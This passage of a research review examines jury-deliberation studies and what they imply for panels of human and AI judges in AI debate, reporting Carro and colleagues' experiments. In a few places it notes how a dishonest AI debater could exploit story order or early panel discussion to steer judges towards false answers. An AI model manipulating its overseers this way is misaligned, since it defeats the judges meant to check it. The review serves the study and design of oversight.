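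This difference of 47 percentage points came from arranging the same facts differently. It is larger than the one Kerr and Jung found, though the two aren't directly comparable, since Pennington and Hastie measured individual votes and Kerr and Jung measured jury verdicts. Burd and colleagues report that mock jurors' verdicts fit the evidence better when it came in story order than when the experimenters sorted it by legal issue. They also report that jurors who got the evidence item by item were less confident. So story order can help jurors understand a case, but it also gives an advantage to a side that tells a false story well while the other side lists true facts. AI debaters can choose how to arrange their points, and swapping the speakers would not remove this advantage.

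A jury that discusses the case after hearing only one side has only that side's story to discuss. If its members agree on a version of events, the other side must replace that story as well as dispute individual facts. This is probably the best psychological reason to expect early lock-in. It is also a reason to let both sides in an AI debate give an opening before any discussion, so that the panel has two stories to compare.

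Early votes can lead jurors to agree faster than discussion can. A straw poll is an informal vote to see where a group's members stand. In the late 1980s, James Davis and colleagues studied the order and timing of straw polls in six-person mock juries. They found that a run of identical votes at the start could sway later voters, even though they had already formed an opinion.

If six jurors are privately split three to three and vote aloud in random order, there is a 10% chance that the first three votes are all on one side and a 40% chance that the first two match. When the first three agree, the fourth juror may wrongly conclude that nearly everyone disagrees with her. If she gives way and the last two jurors do not, the vote is four to two, a majority that exists only because of the speaking order. She may have treated the earlier votes as evidence, as in the cascade model, or she may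 just not want to stand alone, and nobody can tell which from her vote.

Cohen and Berryessa (2026) ran a small pilot study, *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, in which 35 students deliberated by video about a criminal case. There were seven juries, each with five students and one trained assistant. Each student privately recorded a verdict before the discussion. If the five students agreed aloud, the assistant had to dissent and give reasons from the case, which happened in six of the seven juries. Cohen and Berryessa expected the assistant's arguments for reasonable doubt to move students towards acquittal. Instead, among the 34 students whose verdicts were recorded both before and after the discussion, all six who had privately chosen "not guilty" switched to "guilty".

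These six people may have conformed, or the others may have persuaded them with good arguments. Cohen and Berryessa say that a change of verdict can't distinguish the two. The study also had no comparison group without a dissenter. The private ballots did show that the six had started with doubts, which the final verdicts alone would not have revealed. Cohen and Berryessa cite earlier research that found sincere dissent more effective than an assigned devil's advocate at making groups consider alternatives. This may be one reason why the assistant's arguments had so little effect on the verdicts.

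The timing of reasons may matter as well as the timing of votes. Burd and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock judges were much less influenced by emotion if they had to give reasons before deciding, but not if they gave them afterwards. Once people have reached a verdict, they can look for reasons that fit it, so if a discussion starts with a poll, they may spend the rest of it defending their verdicts.

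### Mistakes that enter through discussion

Jurors who talk can also mislead each other about the evidence. One juror states a misremembered detail as fact, and the others later recall hearing it in court. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, because these jurors remember the detail but not where it came from.

In one mock murder trial, 124 people watched the evidence and then read a transcript of a jury's deliberation. Some read a version with six false statements that favoured the prosecution. They often remembered these statements as part of the trial, and those who made this mistake most were the most likely to vote guilty. Taking notes did not protect them. The false details may have pushed jurors towards a guilty verdict, but jurors who already believed the defendant was guilty may also have found incriminating details easier to accept.

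In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues (2024) tested errors that favoured either side. In their first experiment, 275 people read testimony about an alleged sexual assault and then joined an online chat with two simulated jurors they believed were real. A moderator asked eight questions about the case, and both simulated jurors answered the same four wrongly. These errors all helped the prosecution for some participants and all helped the defence for others. For the rest, the two simulated jurors contradicted each other.

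In the first experiment, the type of error made no difference to verdicts or ratings of guilt, but participants more often mistook errors that helped the prosecution for real evidence. The experiment had no group that heard only correct answers, so it couldn't show how much misinformation of any kind changed the verdicts. In the second experiment, 339 people read a deliberation transcript instead. They more often mistook errors that helped the defence for real evidence, and those errors moved their judgments towards the defence. A warning from the judge about misinformation had no effect on memory or decisions. The experiments suggest that jurors can remember false statements from a deliberation as evidence, but that the effect on verdicts is unreliable.

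Simulated deliberation leaves out the main safeguard of a real one, which is that jurors can correct each other's mistakes about what a witness said. The participant always answered each question first and could not respond to the others' mistakes. It is unclear how often real jurors make such corrections. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which up to 31% of juries concentrated on reaching a verdict instead of thoroughly evaluating the evidence. They also cite work showing that group members are less likely to mention information that only they hold, so a jury may never hear a correction if only one juror remembers the detail correctly.

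None of these experiments compared errors made halfway through a trial with errors made at the end, and the comparison could come out either way. A false statement in an early discussion has more time to influence how jurors interpret later evidence. But later evidence may also expose it, which can't happen once the case has closed.

Mistakes have a better chance of being corrected in a debate than in a trial. Judges can check a disputed statement against the transcript instead of relying on memory. If the debaters can read the panel's early discussion, the honest one can also correct a misunderstanding in the next turn. For example, a discussion halfway through Irving and Askell's informal test might have revealed the misreading that led the layperson to pick the liar. But the dishonest debater could use the same discussion to find out which misunderstandings to encourage.

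### From individual jurors to whole juries

The experiments on distortion, story order and misinformation recorded individuals' judgments, while Kerr and Jung recorded juries' verdicts. Deliberation may shrink a bias found in individuals if jurors with different biases correct each other, or increase it if they share the same bias. Research on pretrial publicity gives some idea of when each happens, because it compares jurors before deliberation with juries afterwards. In these experiments, some participants read slanted news coverage of a case before they see the trial.

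Courts often assume that deliberation removes this kind of bias, and some evidence supports that assumption. The review *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a mock murder trial in which individual jurors gave more guilty verdicts if they had read negative coverage. After deliberation, the number of guilty verdicts was similar whether the coverage had been negative, neutral, positive or absent.

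The make-up of the jury also mattered in a study by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy of 495 mock jurors on 96 juries, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*. On some juries, all the members had read the same kind of coverage, and on others they had read different kinds. Before deliberation, jurors who had read coverage against the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read coverage against the prosecution were the least likely. Deliberation strengthened the effect on individual verdicts when the whole jury had read the same kind. As groups, though, only juries whose members had all read coverage against the prosecution showed a clear bias.

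The two results may differ partly because of sample size. An effect that is clear among 495 individuals can easily go undetected among 96 juries, since each jury produces only one verdict. The comparison included at least four kinds of jury, so there were at most 24 of each kind on average, and a difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way.

Majority rule can amplify a shared bias even if no juror reinterprets any evidence. Suppose that slanted coverage leads 60% of jurors to favour conviction, while the opposite coverage leads 40% to do so. If five jurors who saw the same coverage follow their initial majority, 68% of juries convict in the first case and 32% in the second. The 20-point difference between individuals becomes a 36-point difference between juries.

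Jurors who start without a bias may pick one up from others on the jury. In Ruva and Guenther's experiment with 648 mock jurors on 126 juries, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, jurors who had read no slanted coverage took on the bias of those who had. *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?* examines how this happens, using the discussions of 333 jurors on 63 juries. On mixed juries, members who had read coverage against the defendant slanted the discussion of the evidence towards the prosecution, and this slant accounted for the spread of their bias. However, the experimenters assigned the coverage, not the slant of the discussion. Jurors who were already moving towards a guilty verdict may also have talked that way, so the slant could be a result of the change in their views as well as a cause of it.

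A panel whose members all read a debate in the same order resembles a jury whose members have all read the same coverage, while a panel whose members read it in different orders is closer to a mixed jury. Opposite order biases can cancel out when judges vote by private ballot. It is less clear that they would cancel out in a discussion, because in the mock-jury experiments jurors who had read no slanted coverage took on the bias of those who had. If discussion starts early, judges can pass on a first impression before reading the arguments that might correct it.

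Experimenters also have to be careful when they count jurors instead of juries. Once people have talked, their opinions are no longer independent. If $N$ jurors sit on juries of average size $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the members of one jury agree after allowing for everything else, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. For 333 jurors on 63 juries, this is about 106 if $\rho$ is one half. If every jury ends in complete agreement, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective number is just 63, the number of juries. An analysis that treated all 333 final opinions as separate would make its results look much more certain than they are.

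By the same reasoning, Kerr and Jung's difference of 26.5 percentage points between the verdicts of two groups of juries could come from a much smaller difference between the opinions of individual jurors. If juries of five follow their initial majority and the case is evenly balanced, a difference of about 14 points is enough. With larger juries, it could be smaller still. And if jurors neglected the early evidence only because they thought they had "already covered" it, the two groups' private opinions before the final deliberation might not have differed at all.

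## Studies of real juries allowed to talk during trial

Real jurors might treat early discussion differently from mock jurors, whose verdicts have no consequences. Researchers could study this in Arizona after the state began letting civil jurors discuss the evidence during recesses, provided that all jurors were present and reserved judgment on the outcome.

Sources disagree slightly about the date of Arizona's reform. A committee of judges, lawyers and former jurors proposed it in November 1994. *Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) dates the reform to 1995, while a summary of *Inside the Jury Room* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003) gives 1994, perhaps because it counts from an earlier step. The committee wanted the rule for criminal trials too, but the Arizona Supreme Court adopted it only for civil ones.

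### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters thought jurors would understand and remember more if they could discuss testimony while it was fresh. If a juror misheard the date of an injury on the first day, another juror could correct her at the first recess. Otherwise, she might interpret three days of medical evidence based on that mistake and, by the final deliberation, no longer know where her belief came from. Arizona jurors can also submit written questions for witnesses, so discussion can help them decide what to ask before a witness leaves.

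Opponents of letting jurors talk during trial worried that jurors would commit to a view too early, that a forceful juror would dominate, and that jurors would discuss the case before the judge had explained the law. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that jurors might come to share the same biases before hearing all the evidence. The jury would then lose some of the independence that, in Condorcet's theorem, makes several judges better than one.

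Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, point out that jurors hear from both sides in the first half of a trial, because the defendant makes an opening statement and cross-examines the plaintiff's witnesses. Jurors who are forbidden to talk can also make up their minds early, so the useful comparison is between juries with and without permission to talk.

### The randomised field experiment

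*Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* (Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman, 2000) reports an experiment in 161 real civil trials in four Arizona counties. Between June 1997 and January 1998, courts told 85 randomly selected juries that they could discuss the evidence during the trial and told the other 76 that they could not. After each trial, the judge, jurors, lawyers and litigants filled in questionnaires.

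Judges rated the evidence from 1 to 7 according to which side it favoured. The jury's verdict matched the judge's rating in 82% of trials where jurors were allowed to talk about the case before deliberations and 86% where they were not, a difference that was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so early discussion could have lowered agreement by as much as 15 points or raised it by as much as 7.

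The two groups also behaved more alike than their instructions suggest. In 31% of the juries that had permission, jurors reported no discussion before the final deliberation. Some had too few recesses, while others felt uncomfortable or didn't believe the judge had really allowed it. Among jurors without permission, 14% admitted discussing the case with other jurors. If early discussion affects only the juries that use it, the difference between the groups is at most about two thirds of its effect.

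Jurors also reported when they had begun leaning towards one side, changed direction and made up their minds. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found no difference between the groups in when jurors formed opinions or how often they changed them. About a third of jurors in each group began leaning before the defence presented its evidence. However, jurors gave these answers from memory, after reaching a verdict. Nearly 6% of the jurors who were not allowed to discuss the case during the trial said they had begun leaning during such discussions, so they had either broken the rule or misunderstood the question.

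Leaning early can be reasonable. Jurors who voted for the defendant tended to lean and decide earlier than those who voted for the plaintiff. A civil plaintiff has to prove the case, so a juror who finds the plaintiff's evidence unconvincing may not need to hear the defence, while a juror who finds it convincing still does. An AI debate normally has no burden of proof, so a judge has less reason to decide after one side's opening.

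Early discussion seemed to make unanimous verdicts less common. Arizona requires only three quarters of a civil jury to agree. About 32% of the juries allowed to talk during trial were unanimous, compared with 49% of those not allowed to. (The 32% figure combines the published rates for juries that were allowed to talk and did, and those that were allowed to but didn't.) If early discussion had persuaded whole juries to take one side, we would expect more unanimity. The result could still fit a different kind of lock-in, in which individual jurors commit aloud to opposite sides and then refuse to change their minds.

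Jurors allowed to discuss the case during trial also reported slightly more conflict, but Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that the difference was not significant after controlling for the complexity of the case, the closeness of the evidence, domination by one or two jurors and how fully the jury considered everyone's views. The later videotape study found the reverse pattern for unanimity, with 79% of juries unanimous after early discussion and 58% without it. That difference was not significant, and the study had far fewer juries.

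### Why agreement with the judge is a weak measure

The experiment found no sign that early discussion made verdicts less accurate, but it measured accuracy only by agreement with a judge who could also be wrong. If the judge is right with probability $j$, the jury is right with probability $p$, and they err independently, they agree with probability

$$A = pj + (1-p)(1-j).$$

Each point of accuracy the jury loses therefore lowers agreement by only $2j-1$ points. If judges are right 80% of the time, a 10-point loss of accuracy lowers agreement by 6 points. The experiment could not rule out a 15-point fall in agreement, which would correspond to a 25-point fall in accuracy.

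Judges and juries probably share some errors, because they hear the same evidence in the same order. The professional judges in Wojciechowski and colleagues' experiment also gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last. If early discussion increased a jury's recency effect and the judge had a similar bias, the jury could agree with the judge more often while becoming less accurate.

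A high rate of agreement between judges and juries can also be partly due to chance. Hans (2008), in *Empowering the Active Jury*, reports that judges agreed with juries in 78% of trials in the largest study, from the 1950s, and in 63% of 67 civil trials in a later national study. If a judge and a jury each independently picked the plaintiff at random in 65% of trials, they would agree about 55% of the time.

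### What the cameras recorded

Diamond and colleagues filmed 50 civil juries in Tucson during recesses and final deliberations, so they didn't have to rely on jurors' memories. They also filmed the trials, so they could compare what jurors said with what witnesses had said. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part. Lawyers and litigants were much less willing, and the study included only 22% of eligible trials.

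Most of the juries were randomly assigned to have permission to talk during trial or not, but Diamond and colleagues deliberately gave permission to all four medical malpractice juries. In at least one other complex case, the judge didn't want to deprive the jurors of the chance to talk. To keep the comparison fair, they left out the eight most complex trials, which left 30 juries with permission and 12 without. Two of the 30 had no recess in which they could be filmed talking.

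Plaintiffs won 64% of the 28 trials with early discussion and 67% of the 12 without. The margin of error on this difference is about 32 percentage points, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one Kerr and Jung found. The recordings are more useful for showing how jurors used their permission to talk.

Jurors often broke the rule that everyone had to be present for discussions. Diamond and colleagues divided the recordings into ten-minute periods. Juries with permission discussed the case in 54% of the periods when all the jurors were there, and in 28% of the periods when someone was missing. Two juries stopped talking even when a member went to the bathroom, while others grew tired of waiting for smokers and started without them. In 8 of the 12 juries without permission, someone still mentioned the case, though usually only briefly.

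Jurors also did not always reserve judgment. In 22 of the 35 juries that had permission and a chance to talk, at least one juror said who should win or how much the plaintiff should get. Such statements came up in about 11% of the periods available for discussion. Among the juries without permission, Diamond and colleagues found such statements in only one, where the bailiff had mistakenly told the jurors to begin deliberating. In only 12 of the 22 juries, other jurors objected that it was too early to decide.

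These early statements didn't favour the side that presented first. Of the 135 about who was liable, 89 supported the defendant and 34 the plaintiff, while the rest blamed both. Jurors made 79% of all the early statements after at least one defence witness had testified. In one car-accident trial, though, jurors turned against the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's witnesses. They called the case a waste of time and asked whether they could reach a verdict already. After hearing defence testimony, they said more firmly that the defendant was not at fault. They may have judged a weak case correctly, but jurors who had locked in an early view would have behaved the same way.

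### Did early statements predict the verdict?

Diamond and colleagues compared what jurors said about liability during recesses with their positions in the final deliberation. In 8 of 19 juries, at least one juror who had discussed liability in a recess had changed position by the time they first stated a view in the deliberation. By the final vote, at least one such juror had changed position in 11 of 20 juries. Diamond and colleagues take this as evidence that jurors did not commit unwaveringly to their early views.

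However, these figures count juries, not jurors. On the 22 juries with early verdict statements, an average of four jurors had made them. If each of four jurors has an independent 18% chance of changing position, at least one will do so in

$$1-(1-0.18)^4 \approx 55\%$$

of juries. The result is therefore compatible with more than four in five jurors keeping the view they had stated early. Even that wouldn't prove lock-in, because good early evidence can lead a juror to the same answer twice. Nobody recorded the private opinions of jurors who stayed silent, so we can't tell whether speaking made people more stubborn.

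Judges disagreed with juries more often when jurors had made many early verdict statements, which is a reason for more concern. Judge and jury agreed in all 11 trials without such statements, in 10 of 11 trials with one to six, and in only 6 of 10 with nine or more. If the five disagreements had been spread randomly across the 32 trials, at least four would have landed in the last group only about one time in forty. But researchers didn't set how many statements jurors made, and some cases may simply have given jurors more to argue about.

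Two of the four disagreements in that last group have a more specific explanation, which is that jurors learned only at the end of the trial that they could divide the blame. Both were car-accident trials in which the judge would have divided the blame and awarded the plaintiff some money. During the trial, jurors appeared to believe that a partly responsible plaintiff could get nothing, and both juries found for the defendant. In two other trials, the lawyers explained in their opening statements that blame could be shared, and those juries divided it.

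Diamond and colleagues couldn't tell whether the early discussions had made the first two juries less responsive to the final instructions. As a remedy, they suggest explaining the possible verdicts at the start, which would be just as easy in a debate. A panel that talks early should first know exactly what each answer means and what would establish it.

### Correcting mistakes

Jurors used their discussions to check facts. On average, they asked each other for information or opinions about twice per ten minutes of discussion. For five long, complicated trials, Diamond and colleagues compared the outcome of each factual question or disagreement with the trial record. The jurors arrived at the correct fact in 216 of 244 exchanges, or 89%. Most of the rest went unanswered or had no clear answer, and Diamond and colleagues identified only one that definitely ended in an uncorrected error.

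This is more encouraging than Cullen and colleagues' misinformation experiments, in which participants couldn't challenge the simulated jurors' mistakes. Real jurors could draw on notes and each other's memories, and in at least one trial they had notebooks of exhibits. But the count includes only facts that someone asked about or disputed, so it misses any detail that a juror misremembered and everyone accepted.

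In the five trials, 64% of all questions and disagreements concerned inferences from undisputed facts, such as whether an old back problem weakened the plaintiff's claim. The trial record can't settle these. Judges in a debate can already check facts against the transcript, so discussion would have to improve their inferences to add much. The study doesn't show whether discussion improved the jurors' inferences.

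Jurors who were allowed to talk during the trial rated expert testimony easier to understand than jurors who were not (5.35 versus 4.65, on a scale where 7 meant "very easy"). But in Kerr and Jung's mock trial, jurors who had talked early felt they understood the statistics less well. Both results are jurors' own judgments of their understanding, so they don't show whether the jurors understood the evidence correctly.

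### Why the first majority usually wins

Early discussion would be especially risky if jurors routinely gave in to a majority. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with a majority on the first ballot won in about nine out of ten criminal juries, and later research has broadly confirmed this. This result does not necessarily mean that the minority usually conforms.

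However, the same pattern could arise without any conformity. Suppose that one side has the better case, that each of 12 jurors independently has a 65% chance of favouring it at first, and that good arguments eventually persuade everyone else. The better side starts with a majority in 79% of juries and the worse side in 8%, while the rest begin with a tie. Since the better side always wins, the first majority prevails in

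$$\frac{0.787}{0.787+0.085}\approx 90\%$$

of the juries that have one. In this example, the majority wins because it is usually right, and no juror gives way merely because she is outnumbered.

The first vote may also come too late to show what jurors thought independently. In the videotape study, it came about 20 minutes into the final deliberation on average, whether or not the jury had talked early. Diamond and colleagues counted a vote once at least six jurors had shown their position, sometimes only by nodding. If some jurors had already gone along with others during the recesses, the majority in that vote would be partly a result of conformity.

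To measure conformity, researchers would need private ballots cast before any discussion and cases with known answers. They could then compare how often correct and incorrect minorities switch to the majority's view. If good arguments drive the changes, incorrect minorities should switch much more often. If only the size of the majority matters, both should switch equally often. Researchers can make this comparison in experiments with AI debate panels, but ordinary trials rarely have a known answer.

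### Can the field and laboratory results both be right?

Kerr and Jung found a large recency effect in mock juries, while neither Arizona study found a shift towards either side. The Arizona results could mean that the effect cancels out across real trials, as Kerr and Jung suggested, or that it is small or absent.

To test the suggestion, researchers would have to separate trials in which both sides had strong evidence from those in which both had weak evidence. The judges' overall ratings can't do this, because a judge could give either kind of trial the same middle rating. Recency should increase defence verdicts in the first kind and plaintiff verdicts in the second. Let $P$ be the share of trials that plaintiffs win, with $S$ and $W$ marking trials where both cases are strong or both are weak. The useful quantity is

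$$I=(P^S_{\text{talk}}-P^S_{\text{no talk}})-(P^W_{\text{talk}}-P^W_{\text{no talk}}).$$

Recency would make $I$ negative, and commitment to the first side would make it positive. In the earlier example, with shifts of 15 percentage points in opposite directions, $I$ is $-30$ points.

Rates of agreement with the judge might not reveal a recency effect either. If the evidence were so balanced that the judge's opinion was effectively random, judge and jury would agree half the time however the jury decided. Judges in the videotape study agreed with the jury more often than that, in 72% of verdicts in the trials they rated as equally balanced and 88% in the others. A large recency effect might therefore have lowered agreement somewhat, but the fall could easily have been too small for either Arizona study to detect.

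Another possible explanation is that the bias is small in every kind of trial, rather than cancelling out. Kerr and Jung's juries had one discussion, exactly between the two sides' cases. The real juries that were allowed to talk during trial had nearly eight recesses on average after testimony began, and had mentioned 70% of the witnesses by the final deliberation. If jurors neglect evidence because they have "already covered" it, these juries would have neglected much of both sides' evidence.

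The value of $I$ should be clearly negative if the effect cancels across trials, but close to zero if frequent recesses prevent the bias. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need separate ratings of each side's evidence, ideally from people who had read the transcript without knowing the verdict. They would also need to know when each jury talked and what its members privately thought before the final deliberation.

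Even with this information, estimating $I$ would take many trials. If the four groups are equal in size and plaintiffs win about half the time, the estimate has a standard error of roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials. Reliably detecting a difference of 30 percentage points would take about 350 closely balanced trials, or more than 700 if three in ten juries allowed to talk during trial again didn't do so. Diamond and colleagues' recordings contain the order of testimony and the timing of each discussion, but with 50 trials the estimate would be uncertain by more than 50 points either way.

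A mock-jury experiment could test the second explanation with far fewer resources. Some juries would discuss the case once, halfway through the trial, others would have several short discussions during the trial, and the rest would talk only at the end. If a recency effect appeared in juries that had one discussion halfway through but not in those that had several, the schedule of recesses could explain why the Arizona studies found no clear effect.

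## Panels of judges in AI debate

Unlike most trials, AI debates can use questions with known answers, so researchers can score every verdict. As of October 2026, only one known experiment has had panels of people judge AI debates. Carro and colleagues report it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. Its discussion groups talked only after the debate ended, so the experiment provides evidence about final deliberation but not about earlier discussion.

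### The experiment with people

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept 507. Most of those excluded had failed an attention check or rushed. The published counts for the five conditions add up to only 493.

The questions came from ten areas of science and technology, such as quantum computing, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that scientists have captured an image of a black hole or that nobody ever could. They then answered a more specific question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The wrong specific answer always fitted the wrong general belief, and the experimenters included roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs.

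In four of the conditions, each person then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three simultaneous turns per side, and answered again. The second time, one of these groups answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether the debate had changed their wider beliefs. In the fifth condition, people questioned a single consultant.

Participants in two of the debate conditions joined a text chat after their second answer. Some chatted with one to three other participants and a coordinator, a format similar to one that Joaquín Navajas and colleagues used in 2018. The coordinator was one of the researchers and posted only prepared, neutral prompts. Other participants chatted with two AI judges. The experimenters did not tell participants who or what they were talking to, and the groups did not have to agree. Everyone then gave a third answer individually.

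| Procedure | Scored | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
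| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

### How much the debate helped one judge

Among the 92 single judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, and of the 38 who began with the right one, only 4 abandoned it. With a consultant, a similar share of judges corrected a wrong answer (16 of 39), but a much larger share abandoned a right one (18 of 41). Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates had the same pattern. In both experiments, an opposing debater helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers.

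The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. People in the two discussion conditions read the same kind of debate and answered before they talked to anyone, so all three groups had followed the same procedure up to that point. The groups gained 16, 11 and 4 points, and chance could produce differences that large. Across all three groups, 157 of the 324 people were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a gain of 10 points with a margin of error of about 5 or 6.

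The 92 single judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, since someone who tossed a coin for each of 92 questions would do at least as well about one time in eleven. But across all 324 people, accuracy was 58.6%, which guessing would almost never produce. This is still modest accuracy for questions with two possible answers.

All these figures depend on true and false statements that Carro and colleagues wrote themselves from sources such as NASA materials, and no subject experts checked the statements.

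### Whether discussion helped

Discussion barely changed accuracy in the human groups. Of the 127 people, seven switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. The margin of error on this change is between five and six points, ignoring the influence that people in the same room had on each other, so discussion could have slightly lowered or raised accuracy.

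Participants' average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion, but their accuracy did not improve. Before discussion, more confident people were more likely to be right. In the pooled results for single judges and human groups, accuracy was 61% overall but 74% among people who reported a confidence of at least 75. If discussion raises confidence without raising accuracy, designers who want to weight votes by confidence should take the weights from the private ballots cast before discussion.

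The participants had already answered twice, once before the debate and once after it. Either answer may have made them less willing to change their minds during the chat, which lasted only three to ten minutes. If a panel had talked before anyone recorded a verdict, its members' opinions might have shifted much more, in either direction.

### Why voting looks better than discussion

Confidence-weighted voting had the highest accuracy of all the human procedures, and Carro and colleagues conclude that voting gave the largest gains among the panel procedures. However, these votes were hypothetical. After collecting the data, the researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group's vote would have decided. Some of these people came from the single-judge condition. Others came from the two discussion conditions, and for them the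 researchers used the answers from before the chat.

The table therefore compares group scores for voting with individual scores for discussion. Members of the discussion groups were already right 63.0% of the time before they talked, slightly more often than the majority votes. They had also started higher, at 52.0% compared with 43.1% for the voting groups.

The larger gain from voting is mostly arithmetic. If each of three independent judges is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

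$$M(p)=3p^2-2p^3,\qquad M'(p)=6p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is near one half, $M'(p)$ is about 1.5, so a majority vote multiplies a change in individual accuracy by about 1.5. Of the 216 people, 43 corrected a wrong answer and 15 gave up a right one, a net gain of 13 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 19.4 points, the same gain that Carro and colleagues found for the groups. The vote made the improvement from the debate look larger, although these judges had learned no more from it than the others had.

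Confidence weighting added very little. It was right for 47 of the 72 groups (65.3%), compared with 45 (62.5%) for simple majority voting. Carro and colleagues had balanced the groups by general belief. The majority was right in 83% of groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but in only 42% where most had started with the wrong one. A different mix of people would therefore change the overall figure.

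A fairer comparison would use the rooms in which people talked, comparing each room's majority answer before and after the discussion. If three judges are each right 63% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 69% of the time. If they then talk until everyone in a room agrees, without changing average individual accuracy, the majority is also right only 63% of the time, a loss of six points that individual scores would not reveal. With around 40 rooms, a change of majority in two or three of them would be enough to produce this loss. The existing data should allow this check because every participant answered both before and after the discussion, though rooms with two or four members would need a rule for ties.

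### Panels of AI judges

Researchers had used panels of AI judges before. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury that assessed 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers had no human experts to establish who should have won, so they could not check the jury's accuracy, and they did not use the jury for their main findings.

Carro and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, alone and in panels. Most of the stronger models could already answer the questions correctly, so for the panels the experimenters told each judge to hold a particular general belief, true or false. Each panel had three or seven judges, always split two to one or four to three between the true and false beliefs. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Every debate went to panels with a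 true-belief majority and to panels with a false-belief majority.

Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of these panels. Three-judge majority votes were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, while seven-judge votes were right 52.5% of the time before and 56.3% after. The difference between three and seven judges after the debate was not significant either, which Carro and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that larger panels are worth the extra resources.

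The design explains much of this result. Three-judge panels with a true-belief majority voted correctly 95% of the time, and those with a false-belief majority did so 12% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, whatever the panel size, because the experimenters gave half of the panels a misinformed majority. In Condorcet's theorem, a larger panel does better because its majority is less likely to be wrong by chance, but in this experiment the mix of beliefs on each panel largely determined whether the majority was wrong.

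There is better evidence that extra AI judges add little when the best ones make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), language models marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If each judge errs with probability $\varepsilon$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

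$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\bar\rho]$$

for $K$ judges. Three judges with independent errors have a third of the variance of one judge. With a correlation of 0.8 they have 87% of it, so the two extra judges contribute almost nothing. Letting the models discuss their answers did not help either: no discussion group beat its own strongest member.

### Minority judges and forced consensus

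In the three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, the debate moved judges further towards their assigned belief, and discussion moved them back. Among judges assigned a true belief, accuracy rose from 91% to 97% after the debate, then fell to 85% after discussion. Among those assigned a false belief, it fell from 11% to 4%, then rose to 15%.

The changes in judges' answers during discussion look like conformity. When the panel did not need to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of judges in the minority and 5% of those in the majority changed their answer.

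A minority judge may also switch because the others have better arguments, but then judges in a wrong minority should switch more often than judges in a right one. The AI panels allow this comparison:

| Panel | Minority judges with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
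| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who were right gave in to the others more often than those who were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant in the three-judge panels, where conformity alone would explain why judges gave in. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that judges with a false belief may have held on to it more firmly.

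Requiring a consensus seemed to make panels less accurate. Before discussion, the majority was right in 49.0% of 386 panels, and afterwards the agreed answer was right in 44.0%. Discussion moved 24 panels from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. But the experimenters scored a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 cases. If all of those panels had begun with a correct majority, only 8 panels switched from the right answer to agreeing on a wrong one. Agreeing on wrong answers could therefore have lowered accuracy by a net one to five percentage points.

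Panels that voted were right 53.8% of the time, almost ten points more than panels forced to reach consensus. Half of that gap existed before the judges talked, because the panels in the consensus experiment were already less accurate straight after the debate. Even so, a designer has little reason to require agreement. A panel that can't agree could still vote, and the split would show that the question was close.

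### Panels of different models

Discussion helped when the judges differed. The experimenters formed varied panels by picking judges at random from five models made by three companies and giving each judge a demographic profile, with traits such as religion and political affiliation. In varied panels of seven, the share of judges with the right answer rose significantly after discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the share fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Varied panels of three also improved, but not significantly.

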